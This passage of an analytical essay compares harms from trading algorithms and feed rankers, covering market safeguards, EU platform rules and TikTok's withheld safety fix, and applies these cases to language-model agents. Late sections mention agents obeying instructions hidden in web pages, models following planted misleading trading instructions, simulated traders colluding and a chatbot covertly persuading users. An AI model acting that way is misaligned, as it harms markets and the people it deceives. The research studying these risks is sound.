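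The baseline is the same typing mistake with brokers filling the order by telephone. A broker asked to sell $189 billion of shares would almost certainly have called back to check, so automation probably made the error more dangerous by removing someone who could have questioned it. But the algorithm sold gradually and had completed less than 1 percent of the order when the trader canceled it. A program that sold everything at once would have had even less agency, but could have done much more damage.

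### Compare frequency, speed and size

| Event | How the selling happened | Fall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 1962 | People traded by hand, some using stop orders | 5.7% (Dow) | One trading day |
| October 19, 1987 | People sold, and many funds followed fixed rules | 22.6% (Dow) | One trading day |
| May 6, 2010 | Programs carried out most of the trades | About 5% (E-mini) | About 4.5 minutes |
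| May 2, 2022 | An algorithm carried out one mistyped order | Just over 4% (European shares) | Within 5 minutes |

The market falls in 2010 and 2022 were no larger than the one in 1962 and much smaller than the one in 1987, so these cases don't suggest that more automation produces deeper crashes.

**Speed.** The market fell much faster in 2010 than in 1962, though comparing a whole day in 1962 with a few minutes in 2010 exaggerates the difference. In the last hour and a half of trading on May 28, 1962, the Dow lost about 2.4 percent. In 2010, the E-mini lost twice as much in a twentieth of the time. But IBM's 2.7 percent drop in two minutes in 1962 was slightly faster than the E-mini's average pace, so people could make one share fall as quickly as the whole market did in 2010.

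Speed also affects recovery. Prices took three days to recover in 1962 and less than half an hour in 2010. A fast crash gives people less time to respond, but fewer of them may trade at bad prices.

We can't tell from four famous crashes whether automation has made crashes more common. Big falls were not rare before automation. Between 1927 and the crash of May 1962, the Dow had 23 other days with a larger percentage drop than in that crash. A proper comparison would count every crash above a chosen size over many years, including unnamed ones, and allow for changes in regulation, trading volume and the economy.

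With those counts, a researcher could estimate how much of the harm the algorithm adds:

yearly harm = crashes per year × average harm per crash

share added by the algorithm = (yearly harm with it − yearly harm without it) ÷ yearly harm with it

Suppose that hand trading produces a crash every ten years that does 100 units of harm, and automated trading produces one every two years that does 40. The average yearly harm is 10 units by hand and 20 with automation. Automation therefore accounts for half of today's harm, even though crashes happened before it and the new ones are smaller.

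So the events of 1962 don't show that trading programs add nothing. People who have never smoked also get lung cancer, but smoking still causes most cases. Subtracting the baseline from the total harm leaves the effect of the algorithm as a whole, including its speed and the number of people it reaches, and agency may explain little of that effect.

### A simulated network without a recommender

Finding a baseline for feeds is harder, because few large social networks have no ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a network without it. They gave 500 simulated users the age, party, religion and interests of real participants in an American election survey, and had a language model decide what each user would post and repost, and whom they would follow, over 10,000 steps.

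The users sorted themselves by party, and on average about 92 percent of follows stayed within the same political group. A tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and a tenth of posts received 90 percent of reposts. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic model had a simple one. Half of each user's timeline consisted of popular posts by people the user did not follow. They also tested a version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order, which is a better baseline. Inequality in the table ranges from 0, where all users or posts are equal, to 1, where one user or post has everything.

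| | Popular posts from strangers | Newest posts from strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Inequality in followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Inequality in reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Sorting by party | Strong | No weaker |

The popularity rule therefore caused much of the concentration of attention, but not the partisan clusters. Chronological order also strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. The popularity rule was far too simple to count as agentic, so even the harm that came from ranking did not require much agency.

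#### Can language models stand in for people?

The simulation's results depend on how well language models imitate people. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models can carry social biases and are hard to check against real data, and they call their findings a starting point. A model told that a user is a Republican may follow other Republicans because it has learned a stereotype. Two other language models produced the same general patterns, but they probably share some of these biases. Much of the text these models learn from was also written online in the past two decades, so even a simulated network without ranking may imitate people whose habits formed on ranked feeds.

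Some evidence does make simulations more credible for short-term reactions to posts. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include a Meta researcher, simulated 13,835 users responding to real posts from X. Adding news to their feeds changed engagement with news in the same direction as in a comparable study of people. This doesn't establish that simulations can predict whom people will follow over thousands of steps.

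### Two ranking rules, tested on people

Experiments with real readers are better evidence of what ranking adds. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,534 recruited Americans chose from lists of ten news articles about the same event. Each article had a label showing its source's political leaning. Participants clicked on one article and said whether they would like or share it, and their choices changed the order that later participants saw.

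The researchers compared two ranking rules. The neutral one gave an article 1 point per click and showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave 100 extra points for a like or share, and kept separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. Under the second rule, clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20 percent, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centrists' choices did not change significantly.

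An earlier experiment with 432 people helps explain why. Moving an article up one place made people about 1.09 times as likely to click on it, so they were about 2.2 times as likely to click on an article in first place as in tenth (1.09⁹). Readers at the political extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40 percent for others. Assuming 35 percent for the others, a click under the second rule was worth an average of 51 points from an extreme reader and 36 from anyone else. Extreme readers therefore had more influence over what moderate readers on their side saw next.

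This complicates the view that people would behave the same way under any ranking. The partisan preferences were there already, and the second rule amplified them. But the human experiment changed the reward for engagement and personalization together, so we can't separate their effects. In simulations based on the participants' behavior, personalization mattered more for polarization. D'Ignazi and colleagues also measured clicks rather than attitudes, and had only three separate rankings for each topic under each rule.

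Both rules were fixed formulas that did no planning, and neither could find a new way to attract clicks. The additional extremism came from what the formula rewarded, whose clicks it counted, and how readers responded to one another's choices. These causes fit the bad-objective and interaction explanations better than the agency explanation.

### People who post learn what travels

A feed can also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages, so people who post learn which ones will spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people whose beliefs the feed has not affected. A ranker could therefore do serious damage even if trials of chronological feeds find no effect on users' attitudes.

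Clementson's article is a commentary, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* examined more than 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news organizations, and found that people were more likely to share posts about the opposing political side than about their own. This gives politicians a reason to attack their opponents, but the finding doesn't show whether they respond to that incentive.

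Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, found signs that politicians adjust their tone to the engagement their messages receive. In 1.5 million tweets by members of parliament in the UK, Spain and Greece, engagement with positive and negative messages helped predict the tone of later ones. Opposition members responded more to engagement with negative messages, and government members to engagement with positive ones. A scandal could produce a similar pattern by making both politicians and their readers angry for several days.

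*Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (Ramaswamy and Bailey, 2026) found a different result for topics. Divisive subjects such as guns and abortion brought US congressional candidates much more engagement than the economy or health care. But candidates still wrote mostly about the issues voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them. The two studies are compatible if politicians adjust their tone more readily than their subjects. Neither study shows how much politicians would adapt to likes and shares on a chronological feed, so neither can isolate the ranker's effect.

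#### Why trials on users miss this

Most trials change the feeds of a small share of users, which barely affects the rewards for posting. Suppose an angry post gets 100 likes when everyone has a ranked feed and would get 60 if nobody did. If a trial switches off ranking for 1 percent of users, the post gets 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 60 = 99.6 likes, so its author has no reason to write anything different.

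*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) varied the posts shown to 2 million users of a platform called TipTop. They were only 1 percent of its users, so the incentives of the people who wrote the posts stayed the same. Those stable incentives make it easier to measure how a feed affects its readers, but the experiment leaves out how writers adapt to it.

Assigning creators to different rankers doesn't fully solve the problem. If the new ranker gives its creators higher scores, their posts crowd out everyone else's, and the difference between the groups overstates the effect of giving all creators the new ranker. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes a case where such a comparison would have led a platform to adopt the worse algorithm.

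Changes that affect a whole platform can reveal adaptation, although it is harder to rule out other causes. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used trends from before Facebook's 2016 ranking change to estimate what would have happened without it. Facebook meant the change to favor personal posts, but pages produced more political posts afterward, and politics made up a larger share of their output. The US also held a presidential election in 2016, so some of the increase might have happened without the ranking change.

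## Change the oversight: market safeguards and platform duties

If weak oversight explains the harm, better oversight should reduce it even when firms keep the same algorithms and objectives. US stock markets come close to a test of this, because after the Flash Crash regulators limited how far and how fast prices could move but left firms largely free to keep their trading strategies. According to the CFTC, a joint advisory committee published recommendations in February 2011. The main price limits began in 2013. The nearest equivalent for platforms is a European law that requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

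### Price bands, halts and kill switches

A price band is a range of prices outside which exchanges refuse to carry out trades. For most shares in large US companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. Bands are wider for smaller companies and very low-priced shares. A market-wide halt stops trading in all shares when the S&P 500 has fallen far enough since the previous day's close. A kill switch applies to a single firm.

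| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | The price of one share reaches the edge of its band | Exchanges reject trades outside the band, and pause trading in the share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt, level 1 | The S&P 500 is down 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | The S&P 500 is down 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
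| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 is down 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Kill switch | A firm passes a limit that it, its broker or the exchange has chosen, or a person decides to use the switch | The system cancels the firm's standing orders and blocks new ones |

The first two market-wide halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. until the close. Kill switches have no common threshold, because a position that is normal for one firm could ruin another. The Market Access Rule's limits on orders serve a similar purpose before any damage occurs.

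If Accenture's shares had averaged $40 over the five minutes before they collapsed on May 6, 2010, today's price bands would have prevented any exchange from trading them below $38, so the one-cent trades would have been impossible. Exchanges also banned stub quotes in December 2010, which removed the one-cent offers.

Price bands are much less useful against a steady slide, because the average falls along with the price. If a share loses 1 percent a minute, the five-minute average stays only about 3 percent above the current price, so the share never reaches the edge of its band. After 20 minutes it has lost 18 percent. Bands might therefore have failed to prevent some of the damage at Knight Capital.

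### August 2015 and March 2020

On the morning of August 24, 2015, the S&P 500 fell about 5 percent below its previous close within minutes of the opening. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but many individual securities hit their price bands. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds, an average of 2.7 each.

Exchange-traded funds, which include SPY, had the worst problems. Some fell by more than a third in price while the shares they held fell far less. Arbitrage would normally close such a gap, but it is risky when some of the shares aren't trading and trading in the fund itself may pause at any moment. The pauses probably discouraged the trades that would have corrected the prices.

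The bands also moved with the price, so a fund that reopened too low could hit the upper edge of its new band as its price recovered, and pause again. Exchanges later changed the procedure so that a pause lasts longer if buy and sell orders remain badly out of balance.

The market-wide halts had their main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7 percent threshold on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, but never the 13 percent threshold. It closed those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent, so on three of the four days it finished below the level that triggered the halt.

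The March 2020 halts did not stop the fall in share prices, but that fall had a real cause. A halt is meant to give people time to check their positions and find money, not to hold prices above what investors think shares are worth. It is hard to measure whether the halts helped in this way, because the exchanges halted all US shares together and left no comparison group.

A halt may speed up the fall that precedes it. Someone who expects trading to stop after a 7 percent fall has a reason to sell at 6 percent. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and a closure for the rest of the day at 7 percent. Prices hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the second time the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. The narrow gap between the thresholds gave investors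 a strong reason to sell quickly once trading resumed after the first halt, though Chinese shares might have fallen sharply anyway.

Safeguards are also software, and they can fail. On June 3, 2024, a fault in the system that publishes US price bands triggered trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway shares worth more than $600,000 each appeared to lose almost all their value, and the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades made at the wrong prices.

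The market evidence for the weak-oversight explanation is strongest for trades at absurd prices, because a price band can block them regardless of what the trading program was doing. The evidence that weak oversight also explains the depth of a crash is much weaker.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets its strictest rules for "very large" platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Platforms had to declare their user numbers by February 17, 2023, to show whether these rules would cover them (Verfassungsblog, *Action Recommended*, 2023).

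Three articles matter most for feeds. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including those from "algorithmic systems". They must do so at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights, among them the rights of children. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

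Article 38, in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each recommender to have at least one version that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This version doesn't have to be the default or chronological. A list of the most popular videos seems to qualify.

The trial on X gives reason to doubt that the option to switch feeds would do much by itself. About three-quarters of participants were using the ranked feed at the start, although the chronological one was available in another tab.

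### The European Commission's findings

The European Commission, which enforces the law against very large platforms, made three findings in 2026 that bear directly on how feeds hold people's attention:

| Date | Service | Problem | Changes wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay | Phase out features such as infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender |
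| July 10 | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real breaks, make the recommender less focused on engagement |
| November 6 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos in the For You feed | Base recommendations on what users say they want, not on signals such as viewing time |

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticizes the company's risk assessment as well as its design. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. It also found that the app's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents.

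The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes a similar case against Meta. The remedies in the table come from Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which calls the legal basis "contestable" and the finding largely strategic and symbolic.

The November case deals most directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* raises the concern that the more someone interacts with videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Hundreds of videos in a row about what someone eats in a day may be harmful, even if a single one is harmless.

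Officials told Martin that they had analyzed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and had obtained internal documents. They found that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques for varying the feed were ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The officials kept their testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

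TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

All three findings are preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a December 3 notice about scam advertisements, sets out the remaining steps. The company can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a final decision and a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover only after these steps. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, 6 percent of which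 would be about $11 billion.

In the same notice, the Commission found that the danger from scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, which illustrates how a company can assess a risk every year without reducing it.

These cases can't yet show whether oversight reduces harm, because no platform has had to make the changes. If the Commission made platforms replace viewing time with stated preferences, it would also be changing the ranker's objective, so any improvement would support the bad-objective explanation too.

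### TikTok's control group

TikTok has already run an experiment that comes closer to a clean test. It changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from some users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* that these were 10 percent of US users, about 15 million people, and that the purpose was to measure engagement.

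The test became public in August 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a confidential company review of a 16-year-old boy's account. The boy had died by suicide in February 2022 and was in the group without the protection. According to the review's figures, which Reddick (2026) gives in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. Of these, 73 percent had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and 10 percent broke the company's own rules on normalizing suicide or self-harm. According to the review, the protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

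Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok that month, accusing it of having "knowingly withheld a critical safety measure" from millions of Americans, including children, to find out whether protecting users would affect its profits. They asked for the full review and an explanation of why minors were in control groups. Their letter contained 13 questions and set a deadline of September 1, according to *TikTok's safety experiment* (Stanciuc, 2026).

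TikTok told Bloomberg, in a statement Reddick quotes, that it continued to invest significantly in trust and safety, including systems and teams that remove content that breaks its rules. This does not explain why TikTok withheld the protection. It also fits poorly with the review, in which about 750 of 7,500 videos (10 percent) broke the rules, so the withheld feature was not the only control that failed.

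Comparing the two groups could show whether the feature reduced long runs of harmful videos, and perhaps whether it improved users' mental health. One death can't establish that the feature would have saved anyone, but with 15 million people in the control group, even a small difference between them would be measurable. If the groups had the same objective and differed only in the safeguard, the comparison would be better evidence about oversight than anything now public. The difference might be small, since the Commission thinks dispersion doesn't work, but its investigators examined a later version of the app.

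### Australia's change of default

In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that the Australian government wants to go beyond offering a choice of feeds and make ranking algorithms opt-in, so that feeds would be chronological unless a user chose otherwise. Meta and other companies reply that people say they prefer chronological feeds but use them less. Hutchinson points out that less scrolling might be a benefit.

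The Meta trial suggests that the change would reduce time on the platforms but increase the share of content from untrustworthy sources. A national default could also show effects that trials on individual users miss, such as whether people who post for an Australian audience would stop tailoring their posts to the ranking algorithm.

Measuring those effects will be difficult because Australia has also barred under-16s from having social media accounts since December 10, 2025. In *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*, Nowak (2026) notes that only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media when the ban began, and that there is no clear evidence that the apps harm most adolescents. A study of the new default would need to separate its effects from those of the ban, for example by looking only at adults. Introducing the default at different times in different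 states would also help.

### Verdicts in the United States

American juries have begun to reach verdicts. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and by mid-July the companies had appealed (NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026)).

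The court's reasons matter more here than the money. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the companies as at fault for designing their services to be addictive. Other lawsuits focus more on what a company knew or intended. For example, Reddick reports that Meta went on trial in August 2026 against four state attorneys general, who accused it of deliberately making its products addictive to minors.

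These grounds suggest different explanations. A design fault is consistent with a bad objective, though the fault could also be in autoplay or notifications, which have little to do with ranking. A failure to warn users or to act on known risks is consistent with weak oversight. None of these grounds depends on how agentic the software was. A verdict is also weaker evidence about the average user than a randomized trial, because a jury decides whether the evidence about one person meets the legal standard.

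### Why markets stop automatically and feeds do not

A market halt needs a number that everyone can see, a threshold, and an easy way to undo a mistake. A 7 percent fall in share prices is visible within a second, nobody disputes that it has happened, and an unnecessary halt delays trading by only 15 minutes. Traders also have an interest in agreeing to the rule, because any of them could be the next to sell a share for one cent.

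Feeds have no comparable numerical measure of harm. If a feed makes someone depressed, it may do so over months, and researchers may still disagree about the cause years later. Platforms also lose revenue when people stop watching. Meta's temporary measures around the 2020 election were the closest thing to an emergency halt, but people had to decide to switch them on, and the company later withdrew them.

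However, a platform can automatically limit exposure even if nobody can measure harm in real time. Suppose it changed the feed whenever more than half of a user's last 100 videos were about sadness. The boy in TikTok's review watched 7,500 videos in two weeks, or about 536 a day, so the software would have had 100 new videos to check every four and a half hours. The 73 percent average in the review is well above the limit.

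Choosing the limit would be harder for a feed than for a market, because someone who is grieving may find sad videos comforting and software will misjudge some videos. A trial could compare several limits and ask users how they felt afterwards. Feeds have no equivalent of the 7 percent rule because there is no agreed measure of harm, but platforms could still cap repetition without one.

### The cost of ever faster controls

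Defenders of the claim about agency can accept all of this and still object that the need for these controls is itself a drawback of agency. If trading programs are safe only when other programs can stop them within seconds, they need a safeguard that a human broker on a trading floor in 1962 did not.

A comparison that counts only the harm remaining after controls are in place would miss the burden of the controls themselves. Suppose a simple program and a more agentic one each do 2 units of harm under good controls, but the controls add a burden of 1 unit for the simple program and 5 for the more agentic one. The total burden is then 3 units for the first and 7 for the second, even though the remaining harm is equal. The burden of controls includes staff, lost trades, and new kinds of failure such as the false price bands of June 2024.

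The objection is right about directness but less convincing about agency. Knight's router followed fixed rules and still needed an automatic limit. A program that planned ahead at the same speed would not necessarily need a faster limit.

A program that chooses its own methods may need a different kind of control. The simulated traders that learned to collude earned their extra profit by trading less, which is unlikely to set off a price band or a market-wide halt. A regulator would have to catch them by comparing prices with those a competitive market would have produced. That comparison takes far longer than 15 seconds and is much easier to dispute.

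## Carry the cases over to AI agents

People cite trading programs and feed rankers to learn what to expect from newer systems, above all agents built on language models. A person gives such an agent a goal in ordinary words, and it plans the steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser or a trading account. Financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects most of them to remain under supervision in the near term. There is little experience yet with agents that trade freely, so writers turn to older cases.

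Researchers who apply these cases to AI agents don't always choose them well. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) identify risks by writing scenarios, including one in which trading agents in an electricity market herd and collude. As a real example of slow damage, they write that media, ranking algorithms and public opinion interact to produce "consistently increasing social polarization", but the feed experiments don't establish that.

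### Match the mechanism

A past case is evidence about an agent only if the mechanism that caused the harm could also operate in the agent. It helps to compare the objective, the speed, the number of copies, how much of their design the copies share, and whether a person has a chance to step in.

Suppose a bank plans to sell shares for its clients by running 200 copies of an AI agent, each handling one $5 million order. Someone objects that this is how the Flash Crash began.

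| Feature | Sell program, May 6, 2010 | The bank's agent | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of volume | Get the best average price by the end of the day | No |
| Speed | Based its pace on the previous minute's volume | Takes seconds to decide, then passes orders to faster software | Partly |
| Number of copies | One | 200 | No |
| Shared design | The other traders followed different rules | All copies use one model, and rival banks may use it too | No |
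| Chance to step in | Nobody approved each order, but the exchange could pause trading | The same | Yes |

A case can carry over to an agent even if some rows don't match. The feedback loop in 2010 needed a volume target, no price limit, and other traders who quickly resold what they bought. If the agent can call an ordinary execution algorithm and set it to trade 9 percent of volume at any price, the same loop can occur, however capable the agent is. If the bank blocks that setting, the loop is no longer a reason to reject the agent.

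The Knight Capital case applies to AI agents more easily than the feed experiments do, because any software that sends orders needs automatic limits. The feed experiments apply to a chatbot only if its maker trains or selects it for engagement.

The Flash Crash is weak evidence about 200 copies of one model. The sell program, the arbitrageurs and the stop-loss orders followed different rules, and the crash spread because of how those rules interacted. Yet writers most often overstate what the crash shows when they discuss shared design. For example, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) cites it as proof that "algorithms sharing similar heuristics can synchronize catastrophically".

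### What older systems lacked

Language-model agents have broader abilities than recommender and trading algorithms, which could make them safer or more dangerous. An agent might notice that prices were collapsing and stop selling, which the 2010 program could not do. It might also find a profitable method that its owner would have forbidden.

AI agents also act on what they read. An agent that reads the news can trade on a false report, or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page. No news story could have misled the sell program, because it did not read the news.

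AI agents' tasks are also more open-ended. Knight could have listed everything its router was supposed to do and blocked the rest. A bank that asks an agent to "reduce our exposure to oil" can't list every acceptable way to do it, and the agent's worst failure may not resemble any past case.

### Grade a current agent

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex, high-level goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The grades in the last column below are for an agent that fits this definition and has access to a trading account. Those in the column before it are for the simulated traders that Ross and colleagues studied.

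| Trait | Sell program, 2010 | Ordinary feed ranker | Language-model trader in an experiment | Agent with a trading account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Medium | Medium: it could buy, sell or hold | High: it chooses its own steps and tools |
| Directness of impact | High | High | Medium: it acted alone, but in a simulation | High, or medium if a person approves large trades |
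| Goal-directedness | Medium | High | Medium: it usually traded toward the asset's true value | Unknown until someone tests it |
| Long-term planning | Low | Low | Low: it chose one order per round | High: it can plan many steps toward a later result |

The agent with a trading account differs greatly from both older systems in underspecification and planning, the two traits about which they provide the least evidence. The experiments with language-model traders use more similar technology, but they also involve little planning and are mainly evidence about how models behave in a group.

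### Do agents built on one model act alike?

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. In such a market the price should combine what many traders know, but that works only if they make different mistakes. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean identical ones. The researchers convert this into a number of independent forecasters:

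effective number = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × correlation]

For ten copies, this is 10 ÷ 7.3, or about 1.4. For a thousand, it is still about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single copy was right 70.2 percent of the time. That difference is small enough to be chance. Markets of 5 to 40 copies did no better.

Much of the similarity came from preference training, in which developers train a model toward the answers that people or another model prefer. In one pair of otherwise comparable 70-billion-parameter models, preference training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9 to 78.1 percent, so each forecaster improved while the group became less diverse. The questions may exaggerate the problem because they came from a test built around common misconceptions. A human crowd would probably share many of those errors, but the study did not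 include a human crowd for comparison.

Ross and colleagues gave seven newer models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more similar in pairs of more capable models. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. These results are only suggestive, because seven models yield just 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

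The two studies seem to disagree about variety because they made different comparisons. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models, while Ross and colleagues compared only different models. A bank could therefore gain something by replacing copies of one model with several different models, and little more by choosing models from different companies.

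Acting alike is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which an asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. If the true value was $120 and the price was $100, a trader who believed the comments would value the asset at about $92 to $96 and sell it, even though it was underpriced by $20. When these models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

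The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether the models would follow bad instructions. It had no comparison with human traders and only three runs per condition. Still, unlike the Flash Crash, it directly tests the danger of shared design and shared information.

The number of models is a poor measure of variety. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they replaced a factual announcement of layoffs with a more explanatory one, the share of orders from Mistral's agents rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, and the agents as a group switched from selling to buying. In a preregistered follow-up with six new events, adding one favorable and one unfavorable comment to the same facts shifted an average of 21 percent of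 trading decisions between families. A second set of wordings shifted 14 percent, but the same families gained in only three of the six events.

However, Li and Bandyopadhyay cite Hansen and Lee's replication of a classic herding experiment, in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human professionals had. Even without following one another, copies of a model can make the same trade because they process the same news in similar ways.

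These experiments support the interaction explanation. They don't show what effect agency has, because none of them varied how far ahead the agents planned while keeping the objective fixed.

### What financial authorities have said

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, analyzes the problem of shared models mathematically. It argues that a fault in a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

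Suppose that on any day each of the bank's 200 copies has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that costs $100,000. The average daily loss is $200,000 whether or not the mistakes are related. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of more than ten in one day is below 1 in 100,000. If every copy makes the same mistake at the same time, the bank loses $20 million on one day in a hundred.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this shared risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. For irreversible harm, their conclusion depends on the assumption that no review can catch the action in time. This assumption fits a leaked password better than a slow share sale, which a price limit or a trader can interrupt. Their numbers are illustrative, and they say the central open problem is fitting their model to real data.

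In its draft guidance of June 2026, the FSB warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could intervene, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. In the final version, published on October 15, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval (The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". That warning is a reason to be cautious about Chan and colleagues' comparison with an employee.

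In an August letter to the G20 countries, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that Bailey asked firms to prepare for failures that hit many of them at once through shared technology. The guidance and the letter show what regulators consider plausible, but not how often agents fail, and the guidance is not binding.

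### Influence on people

Writers who expect AI agents to manipulate people often cite recommender feeds as evidence, but researchers have now tested chatbots directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. It was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for a charity. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and length.

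Participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a feed's gradual influence. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

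| | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 s.d. | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 s.d. | 21 percentage points |

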